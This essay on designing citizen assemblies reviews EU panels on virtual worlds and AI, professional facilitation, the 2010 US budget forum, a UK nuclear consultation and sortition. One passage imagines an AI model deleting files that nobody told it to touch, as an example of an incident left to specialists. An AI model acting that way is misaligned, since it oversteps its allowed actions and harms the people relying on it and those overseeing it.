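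It was reasonable to ask. The briefing booklet, European Commission (2023), had treated "virtual worlds" and "metaverses" as two names for the same thing. Three months after the panel ended, the glossary in the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2023) defined the metaverse differently, as an "interoperable network of virtual worlds".

Gaps like this weakened the panel's demands. One group asked for an EU legal act on personal data in virtual worlds, "in the case it is not already covered". In its reply, the Commission pointed out that the EU already had a general data protection law, but added that new kinds of data, such as biometric data, might need more thought. If the group had been given a page on existing law, it could have said what that law lacked.

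### The Belgian panel on AI

In the first half of 2024, Belgium chaired the Council of the EU, where national governments negotiate laws. Its foreign ministry used the occasion to bring together 60 Belgian residents, chosen by lot, for three weekends from February to April. Their task was to say what they thought of AI's further development in Europe, what risks and opportunities it brought, and what European governments and companies should focus on over the next five years.

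Negotiators reached political agreement on the AI Act, the EU's main AI law, on 9 December 2023, eleven weeks before the panel first met. The panel was therefore too late to influence the largest European decision about AI. The organisers aimed instead to influence the EU's strategic agenda for 2024 to 2029, which leaders did not adopt until June 2024. That agenda covers all EU policy, so it is hard to trace what sixty people contributed to it.

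The Belgian Presidency of the Council of the EU (2024) explained the organisers' other choices in *A Citizens' View of Artificial Intelligence within the EU*. They asked for a broad vision rather than recommendations because AI changes so quickly that technical advice might soon be obsolete. They left out explanations of how AI works because the participants' expertise was "social and human, not technological". They also gave no opening briefing, because they thought any presentation of what AI is would impose a framework. Instead, the panel began with demonstrations of 15 applications and the participants' existing views.

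Petit and Oleart object that other people's frameworks took the place of a briefing. Participants got their first impressions from the demonstrations and from a list of suggested books, films and television series. The list included books by the president of Microsoft and the head of Microsoft's AI division, along with *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *Black Mirror*. The criticism is fair. The virtual worlds panel's briefing was slanted, but providing no briefing, as the Belgians did, lets whoever speaks first frame the issue.

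More than 40 experts took part over the three weekends, mostly from universities, consultancies and business. Trade unions and digital rights groups were missing, although rights groups were arguing at the time that the AI Act protected people too weakly. After a talk on AI in defence, a participant said that speakers kept mentioning the war in Ukraine but never Israel's use of AI against Palestinians. A moderator interrupted and called on someone else, and the expert returned to the point only briefly.

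Petit and Oleart's most serious allegation is that organisers, worried by how critical of AI participants had been in the early sessions, changed the selection of speakers for the last weekend to "re-balance" this. Adding a speaker halfway through can be justified, for instance when the evidence so far has been one-sided, but the two researchers say that no expert had directly attacked AI. If they are right, the organisers were correcting the participants' opinions rather than an imbalance in the evidence. Petit and Oleart base the allegation on what organisers told them. In their own account, the organisers say only that a third group of experts gave critical feedback on the participants' work.

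That account does include a survey, and its results make the change of speakers look worse. Participants filled in the same questionnaire at the start and at the end. On a five-point scale, their average trust in AI rose from 2.6 to 3.8, their worry about its development fell from 3.5 to 2.8, and their belief that it threatens employment fell from 2.9 to 1.5. The Belgian Presidency of the Council of the EU took this as confirmation that citizen panels transform people. Learning more about AI may well have reassured them, but fifteen demonstrations and a friendlier set of speakers might have done so too. A short questionnaire after each weekend would have shown whether trust rose before or after the speakers changed.

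### Was it citizenwashing?

Environmental campaigners did much to spread the word "citizenwashing", which people use in a strict and a loose sense. *Citizenwashing* (Martins, Hafen and colleagues, 2024) uses the strict sense, in which the convener rules out any serious consideration of what participants say. *Conclusions and recommendations* (2023), from the European Economic and Social Committee (EESC), an EU advisory body, uses a looser sense that also covers politicians who claim public support based on a badly planned process. A badly planned panel with sincere organisers could therefore be citizenwashing in the loose sense but not in the strict one.

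Petit and Oleart make the strict accusation, since they say the panels aligned participants' input with powerful interests "by design". To support it, they need to show that the conveners used the panels to claim public backing and that participants had no real chance to change the policy.

There is decent evidence that officials claim public backing, at least for virtual worlds. In the European Commission's *Laying the Groundwork for Concrete Action*, they state that the panel's 23 recommendations "directly inspired" the strategy. Petit and Oleart, however, found that the strategy's drafters kept the panel's input largely separate and used it to reinforce their own arguments.

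The two researchers rely largely on the panels' results to judge whether participants could have changed anything. The panels recommended investment, innovation and European leadership, all of which EU policy already favoured. The researchers concede that this agreement doesn't prove the panels were steered, but they find it suspicious because industry lobbying had shaped the policy. However, companies can influence a law without influencing what sixty Belgians think of it. People may want Europe to invest in AI because they are worried about jobs or dislike depending on American firms.

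The study cannot show that the organisers changed the result, because it has no comparison with what similar people would have recommended after a different question and different speakers. It covers two panels, both run by the consultancy Missions Publiques with various partners, so the conveners' influence is hard to separate from the effects of the firm's usual methods. The firm also had a commercial interest in a technology panel being held. In Belgium the researchers could follow only the French-speaking working groups. They guarded against bias mainly by challenging each other's notes, which helps less when both people share an outlook, and Oleart had already published a book critical of EU citizen participation.

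The results also fit EU policy less neatly than the study suggests. At least seven of the 23 recommendations on virtual worlds ask for new or amended law, and two of those seven include penalties or sanctions. Petit and Oleart write that only one mentioned binding legislation and only one mentioned penalties, which is roughly true of the exact words. The table lists the seven with two others and shows the specific action, if any, that the European Commission matched to each in its reply of July 2023 or on its later follow-up page.

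| Recommendation | What participants asked for | Average support, out of 6 | Action the Commission matched to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Adapt labour law; restrict services from countries that ignore EU labour law | 5.0 | None |
| 7 | A compulsory, standard way for users to opt in to data collection | 5.0 | A project writing guidance and a code of conduct |
| 12 | Oblige manufacturers to make equipment repairable and recyclable | 4.8 | None |
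| 13 | Make companies pay for their pollution, through penalties and rewards | 4.8 | None |
| 17 | A legal act on personal data in virtual worlds | 5.3 | None; it pointed to the existing data protection law |
| 19 | Rules on when people may stay anonymous, with sanctions for providers | 5.4 | A digital identity proposal already under way |
| 21 | Legal protection, especially for vulnerable groups | 4.9 | None |
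| 4 | EU money for developing virtual worlds | 4.8 | Actions in the strategy |
| 10 | Training for teachers | 5.5 | Actions in the strategy |

Participants gave rules on anonymity, backed by sanctions, their second-highest score, above public money for the industry. The scores are close together, so the order shouldn't carry much weight, but participants would probably have voted differently if the organisers had succeeded in steering them towards a business agenda. The Commission said that its strategy addressed recommendations 4, 5, 10, 14 and 23, which concern funding, discussion forums, teacher training, health research and European leadership. It explained this choice by citing the EU's legal powers and available resources. On the compulsory opt-in, it later cited a voluntary code. Much of the narrowing seems to have happened after the panel ended.

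The Belgian messages don't fit the accusation well either. Participants were surprised to learn that the AI Act rated deepfakes (realistic fake images or recordings made with AI) as low risk, and they asked for a high-risk rating instead, which contradicted a law negotiators had only just agreed on. They suggested financial penalties for suppliers whose AI fails social and environmental criteria, and wanted Europe to be able to force companies to withdraw systems that break its rules. They also said the concentration of AI in a few companies could endanger democracy, and asked for a separate citizen panel on the economic questions.

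Petit and Oleart summarise the economic proposals as calls for private investment, low taxes and public-private partnerships, with little attention to ethics or the environment. The nine messages do contain plenty about investment and competing with other powers, but one is entirely about AI and the environment, another is about keeping humans involved in decisions, and the proposals to explore include a universal basic income.

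Neither panel recommended refusing the technology. The virtual worlds panel didn't ask the EU to stay out of them, and the closest it came was a principle that using them should be a free choice, "without disadvantages for those who are not participating". The Belgian panel opened its text with a participant's poem in which the genie is already out of the bottle. Perhaps hardly anyone wanted to refuse, or perhaps the questions discouraged it. The virtual worlds panel worked in twelve parallel groups, so the organisers could have found out by giving six of them a question that let them reject the technology.

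The study's strongest evidence comes from direct observation: the loaded question, the missing critics, the unexplained film and the interrupted participant. These are faults whatever the panels recommended. The study offers only weak evidence that they changed the recommendations, and none that anyone intended to serve the technology companies. "Citizenwashing" in the loose sense seems fair for the virtual worlds panel, given how much credit the Commission claimed and how selectively it responded. The case for applying the term to the Belgian panel depends heavily on the "re-balanced" speakers, and the organisers could settle that point by publishing how and why they chose them.

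Official reactions to the Belgian panel were warm and general. AGE Platform Europe reported that Dubravka Šuica, a vice-president of the Commission, said at the closing event that AI held great potential but that "we should ensure we leave no one behind". This was one of the panel's own slogans, and it was much easier to agree with than the request to reclassify deepfakes.

### Write down what is open, what is closed and why

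Before drafting a question, a convener should write a single page that lists what participants can change, what they can't, and the reason for each limit. For the Belgian panel it might have looked like this:

| Matter | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The AI Act, including its treatment of deepfakes | Closed for now | Negotiators agreed the text in December 2023; participants may propose later amendments |
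| Belgium's contribution to the EU's strategic agenda for 2024–2029 | Open | EU leaders will not adopt the agenda until June |
| Whether Europe should hold back from some kinds of AI | Open as advice | Participants may recommend it, though Belgium cannot impose it alone |
| Technical requirements for AI systems | Closed | The organisers expect such advice to date quickly |

The column of reasons is the most useful part. The limit in the first row comes from a decision others have made, while the limit in the last row is the organisers' own preference, which participants might want to dispute. A convener may also find that the real reason is "our department has already promised this to industry", which is better discovered before inviting anyone. Organisers should send the page with the invitation so that people can decide whether the open part is worth three weekends.

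The page can offer more when the public is involved early. The European Environmental Bureau, a network of campaign groups, notes in *Citizenwashing* (2022) that the Aarhus Convention, a treaty on environmental decisions, obliges authorities to let the public take part early. The organiser of a panel on AI has a practical reason to do the same, even if no treaty requires it. If most rows are marked "closed", it would be better to wait for the next decision or to call the event an information session.

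A narrow question isn't necessarily bad. France's Citizens' Convention for Climate started from an existing emissions target and worked out policies to meet it. The Belgian panel's questions, by contrast, were so broad that the answers ranged over the retirement age, nuclear fusion, artists' copyright and a European search engine, and no single authority could have acted on them all. Some participants said they knew too little about economics to write the panel's message on the subject, and the panel attached a disclaimer saying its view was not fully developed.

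The organiser can treat the evidence in the same way, by publishing the list of speakers with their employers, financial interests and the reason for inviting each. If the list changes midway, the organiser should put the reason on record. The organiser can check a briefing by showing it to people who disagree with each other, perhaps Renault and a union representing its workers in the virtual worlds case, and printing any objections that remain. Participants should have time to request their own witnesses, and should get answers to their basic questions before they draft anything.

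The European Commission described its standard of balance as covering the main positions of policymakers and stakeholders. This leaves out views that no organisation represents, such as those of people who simply don't want a virtual world.

### Rewriting a leading question

The question to the virtual worlds panel is easy to repair:

- **Leading:** What should guide the development of desirable and fair virtual worlds?
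- **Open:** What, if anything, should the EU do about virtual worlds? It could support them, restrict them, leave them alone or do something else.

The new version drops "desirable and fair", which described the product before anyone had examined it. The words "if anything" let participants answer "nothing", and the question now presents support and restriction together. Participants would still need to know what the convener can do with their answer, so two sentences should follow: "The Commission will publish a strategy this summer. The strategy cannot create a law, but you may recommend one."

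A more recent assembly came fairly close to this. In November 2025 the AI centre at EPFL, a Swiss university, brought together residents of French-speaking Switzerland for four days. Its *Citizen's Assembly on AI* says that AI is transforming society, "but what role do we want it to play?" The question still takes the transformation for granted, but participants can answer "a small one". The organisers also surveyed 734 residents beforehand, so readers can compare the assembly's proposals with what the wider public thought before any expert had spoken. That comparison is not possible for the two panels that Petit and Oleart studied.

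### Which questions suit an assembly

Even a well-worded question will fail if it doesn't suit the participants. Assemblies are good at judging what a society values and how much risk it should accept. Specialists can estimate how likely an AI model is to help someone carry out a cyberattack, but whether faster medical research justifies that risk is a question of values. An assembly can spend several weekends on such a question because the answer won't quickly go out of date.

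Diagnosing a technical incident is the clearest example of a task to leave to specialists. If an AI model starts deleting files that nobody told it to touch, somebody has to read the logs, reproduce the fault and stop it, possibly within hours. An assembly would take weeks just to recruit. The work also requires detailed knowledge of the system, and sharing those details with a hundred people could help an attacker. Ordinary people may still be able to understand what went wrong once someone has explained it.

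Many questions contain both kinds of task. When the Belgian participants said that deepfakes deserved a high-risk rating, they were judging the harm to reputations and elections, which they were well placed to do. But it takes lawyers and engineers to judge whether the legal duties that come with that rating would reduce the harm. The organiser could have split the question, first asking the panel how serious the harm was and what they would give up to prevent it, and then asking specialists which rule would achieve that.

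An assembly can't choose the response to an emergency while it is under way, but it can help set the limits of emergency powers in advance. California's recent recommendations, for example, would let the state order an immediate shutdown of an AI model. An assembly could consider who may give such an order, how much evidence they need, how long the order lasts without renewal and which services, such as hospitals, must keep running. According to EPTA's *Citizens' Panel on Preparedness*, the Commission brought 150 people together in 2026 to recommend how the EU should prepare for emergencies.

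After an emergency, the same assembly or a new one can review what officials did. Specialists would first establish the facts, and members would then judge whether officials had stayed within the limits and whether those limits were sensible. Members would need access to the records and some assurance that officials had not selected only the flattering ones. They would not need much computer science to question, for example, why officials kept a model offline for thirty days when the limit was ten.

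## Choosing who convenes, pays and facilitates

Many conveners have an outside firm run their panels, as the European Commission and Belgium's foreign ministry did. A facilitator is a person or firm that runs the discussion without being a party to the decision. A good one keeps loud participants from crowding out quiet ones, holds the group to its task and records what people said, even if the client hoped to hear something else. Participants can see this happen and usually appreciate it.

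Participants can't watch the client and the firm agree the contract. The client chose the question, the dates and the budget before the facilitator arrived, and will decide whether to hire the same firm again. A firm that tells a ministry its question is loaded may therefore lose future work. If the question is only where to cut a budget, even a facilitator who runs the discussion fairly helps the client avoid a discussion of whether to cut it.

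### The public engagement industry

Caroline Lee, a sociologist at Lafayette College, spent five years studying the Americans who do this work and published the results in *Do-it-Yourself Democracy* (2015). *21st Century Town Hall Meetings in the 1990s and 2000s* (Lee, 2019) describes the fieldwork. Lee trained as a facilitator, attended the profession's conferences, informally interviewed more than fifty people and helped to survey 345 practitioners. Lee also studied three meetings of over 1,000 people run by AmericaSpeaks, then a leading non-profit in the field, and volunteered at two of them. At an AmericaSpeaks meeting, people sat at tables of about ten, each with a facilitator and a laptop, and voted on keypads. Video links connected participants in different cities.

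Lee's strongest finding is that public agencies, companies and charities typically bought deliberation when cuts, redevelopment or a reorganisation had made people angry or were about to, and when other ways of managing the anger had failed. The best evidence comes from the large meetings that AmericaSpeaks held after Hurricane Katrina, in New Orleans and in the cities to which residents had fled, to discuss a plan for rebuilding. In a study for the foundations that paid for the meetings, none of the local leaders interviewed saw the first meeting mainly as a way to improve the plan, and some had not looked at the preliminary report on residents' recommendations. The leaders wanted public support, and according to the study, "substance was almost irrelevant" to them.

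Lee ran a table in Dallas at the follow-up meeting in January 2007. AmericaSpeaks had rehearsed the wording of the options so thoroughly that Lee expected few surprises in the votes. Organisers can use rehearsals to catch confusing questions, but also to learn in advance which wording will produce an answer the client will accept.

Lee's *The upsizing of public deliberation has downsized citizen expectations* describes facilitators as extremely careful people who worry about sponsors misusing their methods. The problem is what sponsors leave off the agenda. AmericaSpeaks ran events on childhood obesity for a campaign whose sponsors included Cadbury Schweppes, Campbell Soup and ConAgra Foods. At forums of this kind, according to Lee, organisers encouraged food companies to promote healthy habits, but regulating or taxing those companies was not up for discussion.

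Lee's broader claim, that professional deliberation makes people less inclined to organise and protest, has weaker support. Researchers surveyed a random sample of participants before and after a four-day performing arts convention in Denver in 2008. People were less interested in collective action at the end, although the purpose of the meeting was to plan it. But this was a single convention of arts professionals. In New Orleans, 93% of participants promised to stay involved, though a promise made at the end of an emotional day is also weak evidence.

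Reviewers mostly accepted the criticism of clients but disagreed about how far to take it. Beem (2016), in *Review of Do-It-Yourself Democracy*, agreed that whoever pays can quietly remove options from discussion, but found too little argument for the book's thesis that deliberation serves "extreme capitalism". In a symposium on the book (Spillman, O'Mara and colleagues, 2016), Philip Lewin admitted that he was at first inclined to dismiss the practitioners as phonies. Margaret O'Mara thought the uncomfortable lesson was that a great meeting is no substitute for carrying out a policy. Lee replied that the book was very much a product of the late Bush and early Obama years. This is a limitation, since money was short everywhere then and clients of every kind had cuts to discuss.

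### What a facilitator controls

A facilitator makes dozens of small decisions an hour, and most of them would affect the result even if the client had no preference.

Who sets the subject depends on the speaking order. If everyone speaks once before anyone speaks twice, the group hears a shy participant's worry early. In an open discussion, the group may spend twenty minutes on whatever the quickest person to speak brought up.

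The facilitator also decides what goes on the flip chart. Suppose a participant says, "I don't trust the company to test its own model." The facilitator could write "testing", "independent testing" or "doesn't trust the company". The first omits the objection, the second turns it into a proposal the participant may not have meant, and only the third keeps it. Someone then sorts the notes under headings and tends to leave out remarks that don't fit any of them.

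Time matters just as much. At AmericaSpeaks' 2010 budget discussion, tables had two hours to weigh 42 options, less than three minutes for each. Nobody can examine a change to the pension system in three minutes, so participants had to rely on the printed summary of pros and cons. Finally, the facilitator or the agenda determines when and how people vote. A vote taken straight after a moving speech may come out differently from one taken after lunch, and a facilitator who asks "Are we all agreed?" will get fewer objections than one who hands out ballots.

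### One task, three styles

Researchers have rarely compared styles of facilitation on the same task. *Diversity in Facilitation* (von Schneidemesser, Oppold and Stasiak, 2023) describes one such comparison, in which seventeen residents of Magdeburg, Germany, worked in three groups in June 2019. Each group had up to three hours to recommend ways of making the city centre more attractive to pedestrians. All three had the same briefing, map and answer forms, and the city had agreed to review their ideas.

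The first group, of five people, had no facilitator. A man suggested a procedure at the start and did 31% of the talking. The group made a woman its scribe after he remarked that women mostly have better handwriting. The role gave her some power too, because she read out the questions on the form and pressed the others for the detail she thought the city wanted. The group jumped between topics and left many unfinished. One person went home after an hour and a half, and the rest stopped fifteen minutes later.

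A professional facilitator led the second group, of seven people, using what the researchers call the multi-method approach, a mix of exercises done alone, in pairs and as a group. Participants phoned acquaintances who might see things differently and studied profiles of people not in the room, such as a delivery driver and a young woman in a wheelchair. The facilitator suggested that everyone use first names and talked about how to listen.

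The third group had five participants and tried dynamic facilitation, in which the facilitator talks with one participant at a time while the others listen. The participants sat in a row facing four flip charts, one each for solutions, concerns, information and questions. The facilitator let each person finish, wrote down the points and sometimes checked the wording. When someone raised a concern, she often asked whether they had a solution. The listeners fidgeted, but this group had the fewest interruptions.

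Afterwards everyone filled in a questionnaire. The table shows average answers, with 5 the highest.

| Question | No facilitator | Multi-method | Dynamic facilitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfied with the outcome | 3.8 | 4.9 | 4.8 |
| Easy to bring in my ideas | 4.6 | 4.4 | 4.2 |
| How different the perspectives were | 1.8 | 1.3 | 4.2 |
| Learned new things | 3.0 | 3.6 | 3.8 |
| Will become active with others to help shape the city | 4.0 | 4.9 | 3.2 |

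The multi-method group was the most eager to work with others and noticed the least disagreement, while the dynamic facilitation group was the least eager and noticed the most. A client who wants goodwill would therefore choose a different facilitator from a client who wants to hear objections. Both groups were satisfied, so satisfaction scores would not show which of these outcomes the client had got.

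Neither professional evened out speaking time, which was about equally uneven in all three groups. The two quietest members of each group were women.

The results come from seventeen people, and von Schneidemesser and colleagues present them as exploratory. The third group may simply have contained people who disagreed more. The researchers also helped design the multi-method session, which scored highest on satisfaction. To separate the effects of the method from those of the people involved, someone would have to repeat the exercise with many groups and several facilitators for each style.

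### The American budget discussion of 2010

On 26 June 2010, AmericaSpeaks gathered about 3,500 people at 57 sites to discuss the US federal budget. Each table chose from a list of spending cuts and tax rises, aiming to cut the 2025 deficit by $1.2 trillion, about half the projected total. AmericaSpeaks was due to present the findings to President Obama's fiscal commission four days later.

Critics attacked the event before it began, largely because of one funder. The MacArthur Foundation's *Americans Come Together to Send Strong Message to Congress about Fiscal Future* lists the Peter G. Peterson Foundation as a sponsor, along with the Kellogg and MacArthur foundations. Peterson, a billionaire investment banker, had a reputation on the left for wanting to cut Social Security (the public pension system) and Medicare (health insurance for older people). Five days before the event, the economist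 Dean Baker wrote that Peterson largely funded AmericaSpeaks and that the framing "virtually guarantees" a majority for big cuts to both programmes (Baker (2010), in *America Speaks Back*).

Baker seems to have been wrong about the money. Levine (2010), a member of AmericaSpeaks' board, called the claim "flatly false" and wrote that Peterson had given less for this event than several foundations with a liberal reputation. A board member has an interest in saying so, but the grant records support his account. The Peterson Foundation lists a grant of $310,000 for the discussion, while the MacArthur Foundation's *Grantee Profile* lists two totaling $900,000.

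The complaint about framing was better founded. Esterling, Fung and colleagues (2010) conceded in a university evaluation, *The Difference that Deliberation Makes*, that the event was narrowly framed "from some vantages". The list did not let participants accept higher deficits or make dramatic cuts at once. But they could write in their own ideas and were free to miss the target, as just over half of the tables did.

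AmericaSpeaks' report to Congress, *Finding Common Ground on Our Fiscal Future* (2010), records 85% support for cutting defence spending by at least 5%, the most popular measure. For Social Security, 60% wanted high earners to pay contributions on more of their income, while no cut in benefits won a majority. An extra tax on incomes above $1 million and a carbon tax each got 54% support.

Baker was therefore wrong about Social Security and partly right about Medicare. In the category covering Medicare and Medicaid, the programme for people on low incomes, 61% accepted a cut of at least 5%, though only about a third wanted 10% or more. The printed choices were three sizes of cut or no change. The Campaign for America's Future's *In Deficit "Town Meetings," People Reject America Speaks Stacked Deck*, a hostile account, describes participants demanding the chance to vote for a single public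 health insurer instead. When AmericaSpeaks' president explained how to write that in, crowds in several cities cheered loudly.

The first figures that AmericaSpeaks released were wrong because its voting software sometimes counted participants twice when they pressed a button more than once. According to an article in HuffPost (2010) by an employee of the Economic Policy Institute, a left-leaning think tank, the original figures showed 52% in favour of raising the age for a full pension to 69. The corrected figure was 39%. AmericaSpeaks wrote that the correction did not significantly shift overall priorities, and the ranking of the top choices stayed about the same. But a majority for a later pension age had become a minority, and the correction came in July, after the date set for the presentation to the commission.

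The results contradicted the critics who had predicted a rigged vote, but they don't prove that the framing was harmless. Esterling and colleagues surveyed participants at the start and end of the day. Among liberals, 28% became more favourable to slowing the growth of programmes like Social Security and Medicare, and 19% became less favourable. The figures for conservatives were almost identical. Conservatives also moved towards defence cuts, with 39% becoming more favourable and 9% less. All of these shifts could have come from spending a day on the single goal of reducing the deficit, or from other participants' good arguments. As with YouChoose, the organisers tried only one version, so nobody can tell which explanation is right.

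The political right also attacked the event, calling it a pageant designed to scare people into accepting higher taxes. A process can be unfair to two groups at once, so criticism from both sides does not prove that it is balanced, though organisers sometimes take it as proof.

### The British nuclear consultation of 2007

In 2003, the British government promised "the fullest public consultation" before it would support new nuclear power stations, according to Solicitors Journal's *Power hungry*. It backed building them in July 2006, after a consultation. Greenpeace took the government to court and won in February 2007 (Monckton Chambers' *Greenpeace Wins its High Court Bid*, 2007). The judge found that crucial information on the stations' cost and waste disposal had become available only after the consultation ended (World Nuclear News' *Consultation ruled 'seriously flawed'*).

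This ruling was more useful than any the Bay Area's critics got, because the judge examined whether the consultation itself had been fair. The 2003 promise had given Greenpeace the right to expect a consultation. If a convener promises a full consultation in writing, its opponents can enforce that promise.

The government tried again in September 2007, using a research company, Opinion Leader, to run public meetings as part of a consultation called Talking Energy. Deborah Mattinson, the company's joint chairman until that year, advised the prime minister, Gordon Brown. The company insisted that she had played no part in the project, and nobody seems to have shown otherwise, but people who already thought the government had made up its mind were unlikely to be reassured. *Opinion Leader Research*, a page on Powerbase, a wiki critical of the industry, records that Greenpeace, Friends of the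 Earth, WWF and Green Alliance withdrew because they thought the presentations distorted the evidence.

Greenpeace (2007) complained to the market research industry's standards body on 14 September and followed up with a 33-page complaint on 10 October. One disputed chart, reported by The Independent, coloured nuclear and renewable energy green, and coal, oil and gas blue. Participants had come partly to discuss whether nuclear power belongs with wind and solar, and the chart had already grouped them together.

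The Market Research Standards Board ruled in October 2008 that Opinion Leader had broken its code "in one respect". It found that some of the information was inaccurate, misleading or unbalanced, which created "a material risk" of leading participants towards a particular answer. It did not find that anyone's answer had changed or that the company had meant to mislead. Nor did it fault the people who ran the tables, who may have been even-handed despite the flawed slides.

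Opinion Leader replied that the board was "not competent to assess" deliberative methods (Research Live's *Agency chief talks regulation (or lack of it) for deliberative methods*, 2008). The company had a point, since participants in a day of discussion can challenge a slide in a way that survey respondents can't. But they can only challenge what they notice, and most people don't know beforehand, for example, what a nuclear power station costs.

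The ruling had little effect on policy. It came 13 months after Greenpeace first complained, and the government said the criticism did not undermine its decision, according to Research Live's *UK government stands by nuclear policy after MRS code breach*. The board's procedure applied to Opinion Leader, as a partner of the Market Research Society, but did not bind the ministry that had commissioned the work.

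Someone asked for official documents about Greenpeace's complaint, and the government released some and withheld others. In June 2010, almost three years after the meetings, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces access to public records, upheld a complaint about how the government handled the request (ICO's *Department of Energy and Climate Change*, 2010).

### Safeguards, their costs and their limits

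Every arrangement leaves the client some influence, because somebody has to set the task and pay for the process. Five safeguards can reduce that influence or make it visible.

| Safeguard | What it costs | What it cannot prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed funding | Months of fundraising, and several funders who may each want a say | A narrow question on which all the funders agree |
| An oversight group that includes opponents | Slower drafting, and the risk that members stall or walk out | Mistakes that every member misses |
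| Published contracts and scripts | Staff time, and lines that critics can quote out of context | Pressure by telephone, or a facilitator who departs from the script |
| Outside observers | Fees and travel, and participants who may speak less freely | Decisions made before the meeting or after it |
| A complaints route | A body with the staff and expertise to rule quickly | A convener who ignores the ruling |

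AmericaSpeaks' mixed funding did little to calm critics, who focused on the funder they distrusted. Publishing the amounts with the invitation would have helped, because people would not have had to rely on a board member's word. Independent money is also hard to find. AmericaSpeaks relied on grants and contracts for 19 years and closed in January 2014. Levine concluded that the people who really care about open-ended deliberation don't have much money to pay for it.

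AmericaSpeaks also had a large advisory committee, whose members ranged from the conservative Heritage Foundation to the Economic Policy Institute and a lobby group for preserving Social Security. The think tank's president sat on it, and one of his staff commented on the drafts and later wrote in HuffPost that the materials were not what they would have written but offered a wide, if incomplete, range of options. That is about as much praise as an organiser can expect from an opponent, and it is more credible than praise from a supporter. The committee still missed things, and the political scientist Benjamin Page, whom Sides (2010) quotes in *Final Thoughts on the America Speaks Forums*, complained of several outright errors in the briefing.

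Opponents need some power over a process before they lend their names to it. They should see both the question and the briefing while these can still be changed. Otherwise, they may do better to leave, as the British environmental groups did. If every opponent has left, the convener should find out why before holding the first meeting.

Publishing the contract and the facilitators' script is probably the cheapest of the five. The contract should state who wrote the question, who can change the slides, what other work the firm does for the client and whether the firm may object in public. It should also state that the fee doesn't depend on the result. If the British government had published its slides a month before the meetings, Greenpeace could have objected to the colours on the chart in time for it to be reprinted.

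Observers are good at noticing what happens in the room, and much of what we know about the panels in Brussels and the meetings in New Orleans comes from researchers who sat through them. Their independence also needs checking. The MacArthur Foundation paid for both part of the budget discussion and its evaluation. The evaluators disclosed this and criticised the framing anyway, but a funder with no stake in the event would have been a better choice.

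A complaints route only helps participants if it can resolve complaints during the meeting. The organiser could name two or three people, acceptable to both supporters and opponents of the policy, to be on call throughout the process. If they find a slide misleading, the facilitator should read out the correction before the next vote.

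## Choosing who takes part

If most participants already agree with the convener, an open question and a careful facilitator will make little difference to the result. Conveners can let anyone come, invite organisations or draw names by lot. Each method leaves some people out and draws different accusations.

| Method | Who tends to be missing | Usual accusation |
|---|---|---|
| Open attendance | People who are busy, who never hear of the meeting or who will only be affected later | Activists captured it |
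| Invited organisations | People whom no organisation represents | Lobbies captured it |
| Selection by lot | People who ignore or refuse the invitation | The convener hand-picked the members |

### Open meetings and invited organisations

Some of the best evidence on who speaks at open meetings comes from the Boston area. For *Who Participates in Local Government?*, Einstein, Palmer and Glick (2018) used the minutes of planning and zoning meetings in 97 cities and towns to match people who spoke about new housing to the voter register. Speakers were 59 on average, compared with 51 for other voters, and only 43% were women. Speakers had voted in about half of recent elections, nearly twice the usual rate. In Arlington, the one town where the researchers checked property records, renters made up 39% of the population but 22% of the speakers.

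Of the comments, 63% opposed the proposed housing and 15% supported it. Yet in a 2010 referendum, 56% of voters in these places had chosen to keep a state law that makes affordable housing easier to build. The comparison is loose, because people can support affordable housing in general and still object to a block next door. But officials who heard only the speakers would have had a very skewed picture of public opinion.

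Balancing the audience by age and sex would not have fixed this. Among those who spoke, older people were no more likely than younger ones to oppose a project, and women were slightly less likely than men to support one. Einstein and colleagues suggest that the imbalance depends on who stands to lose. Neighbours bear a new building's drawbacks and receive a notice about the hearing, while its future residents may live in another town and never learn of it. A public hearing on AI in recruitment would have the same problem, since software firms and campaigners would turn up but next year's job applicants probably would not.

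Holding the meetings online did not help much either. *Still Muted* (Einstein, Glick and colleagues, 2021) found that when the pandemic moved them to video calls in 2020, homeowners were still heavily overrepresented, and 13% of comments supported new housing while 61% opposed it. But 2020 was an unusual year, and renters and parents of young children may have had less time than normal. Online consultations also make it easier to submit automated comments.

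When people say that activists have captured an open process, the audience may have been unrepresentative without anyone having organised it. In the original Boston study, 83% of speakers appeared at only one meeting.

Inviting organisations avoids some of this, because the convener can make sure that each known interest is represented. Organisations also know the subject and can send someone at short notice. But many people have no organisation to speak for them, such as those turned down for a loan by an AI model. The convener also decides which groups count as stakeholders, so critics can accuse the groups of lobbying and the convener of hand-picking them.

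### Selection by lot, step by step

Selection by lot is partly a response to these problems. Chwalisz, writing for the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, argues that it can protect a process from the overwhelming influence of vested interests. The most common version, used in 59% of the deliberative processes in the OECD's count, is two-stage selection, with one draw for the invitations and another for the seats:

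1. The organiser decides how many seats there are and sets quotas that match the population, such as 24 to 26 women on a panel of 50.
2. The organiser picks several thousand people at random, usually from a population register or a list of addresses, and invites them.
3. People who want to take part reply with their age, sex, education and so on. They form the pool.
4. A computer draws the panel at random from the pool, allowing only combinations of people that meet every quota.

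Bürgerrat's *How sortition works* describes how organisers drew invitations for a German assembly with 160 seats. They expected 3% of people to accept, so they planned to draw 5,333 addresses. They first drew municipalities at random. If the invitations would have gone to more than 2% of the population, they added another municipality, so that a family or circle of friends could not represent a place by chance. If exactly 3% had accepted, there would have been 160 volunteers for 160 seats, and the organisers could not have chosen among them to meet quotas. Organisers need several volunteers for each seat for quotas to work.

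Quotas are necessary because the pool never looks like the population. Graduates, for instance, accept more often than other people. Lisbon's citizens' assembly did without quotas or reserved seats, and its members more often had white-collar jobs and more formal education, according to *Who Participates in Deliberative Democracy (and Does it Matter)?*

Quotas give volunteers unequal chances of being selected. If few people without a degree volunteer, each of them must have a better chance than a graduate. Badly designed software makes the chances much more unequal than they have to be. Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues (2021), in *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies*, examined the pools of volunteers for ten real panels. In the largest, 1,727 people volunteered for 110 seats, an average chance of 6.4%. A widely used program gave some of them a chance of 0.03% or less. The researchers'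 own program met the same quotas and gave everyone a chance of at least 2.6%.

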